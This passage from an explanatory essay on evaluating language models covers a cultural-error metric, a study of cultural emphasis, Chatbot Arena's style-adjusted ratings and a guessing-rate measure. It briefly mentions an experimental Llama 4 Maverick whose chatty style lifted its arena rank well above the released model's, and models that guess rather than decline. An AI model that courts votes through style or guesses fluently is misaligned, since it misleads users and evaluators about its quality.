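At those rates, a larger share of ExCAM's warnings would be wrong on ordinary text with fewer errors. If one text in ten contained a cultural error, ExCAM would correctly flag 7.2% of all texts (0.10 × 0.72) and wrongly flag 11.7% (0.90 × 0.13), so only about 38% of its warnings would be right. ExCAM could still help a knowledgeable reader decide what to check first.

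Artificial errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own. Replacing Lunar New Year with Christmas as China's main family holiday, for example, is a very different error from writing a story in which every detail is Chinese but the family behaves like an American one. ExCAM also can't evaluate a culture that its underlying model has no information about.

Some of ExCAM's training examples treat the majority opinion as the correct one. In one, a model playing a typical Malaysian answers a survey question with "Not well at all". ExCAM marks this as an error because the most common answer in Malaysia was "Not too well". Many Malaysians presumably gave the same answer as the model, so a metric trained this way could penalise a realistic character for holding a minority view.

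### What residents consider important

A text can be accurate and full of local detail but still dwell on things that residents care little about. In *Cultural Authenticity* (April 2026), MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues used a survey that had asked people which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. They sorted the answers from nine countries into 11 categories and calculated each category's share. They sorted descriptions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same way, using 425 per country from each model.

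Residents' priorities were uneven. Architecture and physical spaces made up 45% of their mentions on average, customs 14%, and food 7%. Food ranged from 1% in India to 14% in France. The models tended to mention a bit of everything, like an encyclopedia. GPT-4o and Claude matched residents' priorities less closely for countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend.

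The researchers also subtracted the residents' shares from each model's shares and found that the three sets of differences correlated at about 0.97. They conclude that the models share a bias from their training. But the calculation subtracts the same uneven residents' figures from every model's much flatter ones, which produces a high correlation almost automatically. If the models' shares varied independently around an even split, then

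correlation = variance of residents' shares / (variance of residents' shares + variance of a model's shares).

The residents' average shares have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If each model's shares had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation would be 144/(144 + 4) = 0.97, even if the models had nothing in common except that their shares barely varied. The figure still supports the practical point that switching between these models won't help much.

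The researchers also say that the models neglect people's deeper values in favour of what a tourist would notice. Their figures don't clearly support this. Values, norms and beliefs made up 7% of residents' mentions, and would make up 9% of a model's output if it gave all 11 categories equal space. The survey question mentioned "artifacts" first, which may have encouraged people to name buildings and objects. People and models also answered different questions, since many of the models' prompts were practical requests.

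The comparison measures only emphasis. An invented temple would count as a mention of architecture just as a real one would, so a model could match residents' priorities perfectly with false content.

### Subtracting style from people's votes

Public rankings of chatbots usually rely on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. It fits a Bradley-Terry model, which works much like the Elo formula:

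probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the strengths of the two models. A difference of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

In August 2024 the ranking's developers Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang added terms for style, as they explain in *Does Style Matter?*:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c₁L + c₂H + c₃T + c₄B)).

L is the difference in length between the two answers, and H, T and B are the differences in headings, list items and bold text. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, then rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The fitting procedure estimates the models' strengths and the style effects (c₁ to c₄) together. A model that wins mainly when its answers are longer will therefore get a lower strength than it would from its wins and losses alone.

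Length had the largest effect, about 0.25, compared with about 0.03 or less for each kind of formatting. Between equally strong models, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of the time. Adjusting for style moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models of the day and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the top version of ChatGPT. LMArena made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025.

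The main objection to adjusting for length is that longer answers are often better because they contain more. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a difference in strength of about 0.40, and A's answers are longer by one standard deviation on average. The adjustment subtracts about 0.25, leaving 0.15, which lowers A's expected share of wins to 54%. This is right if the extra length is padding, but it removes real merit if the extra length is useful explanation, and we can't tell which from the votes alone. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that a link between length and quality could distort their results.

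Votes from ordinary use can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content, because models that write longer answers usually include more content. A perturbation test could separate them by comparing short and padded versions of the same answer.

The adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only the features in the formula. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. It came second in the ordinary ranking and still fifth after the adjustment. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd. The two versions may have differed in more than style, but a charming tone is hard to measure by counting words and headings.

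Nor does the adjustment help voters who can't check the facts.

### How often models guess

Tests that measure one kind of content failure can reveal differences that an overall ranking hides. The firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and records whether they answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline. It then calculates what it calls the "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

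The same calculation for the cultural questions in the *MSQA* benchmark shows that GPT-5.5 guessed on about 96% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 on about 36%. The difference matters because a fluent guess can read just like a correct answer.

A user needs to know both a model's accuracy and its guessing rate, because the guessing rate alone doesn't show how often the model is wrong overall. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest gives wrong answers to 6% of all questions. A model that answers 40% correctly and guesses on 15% of the rest is wrong on 9%.
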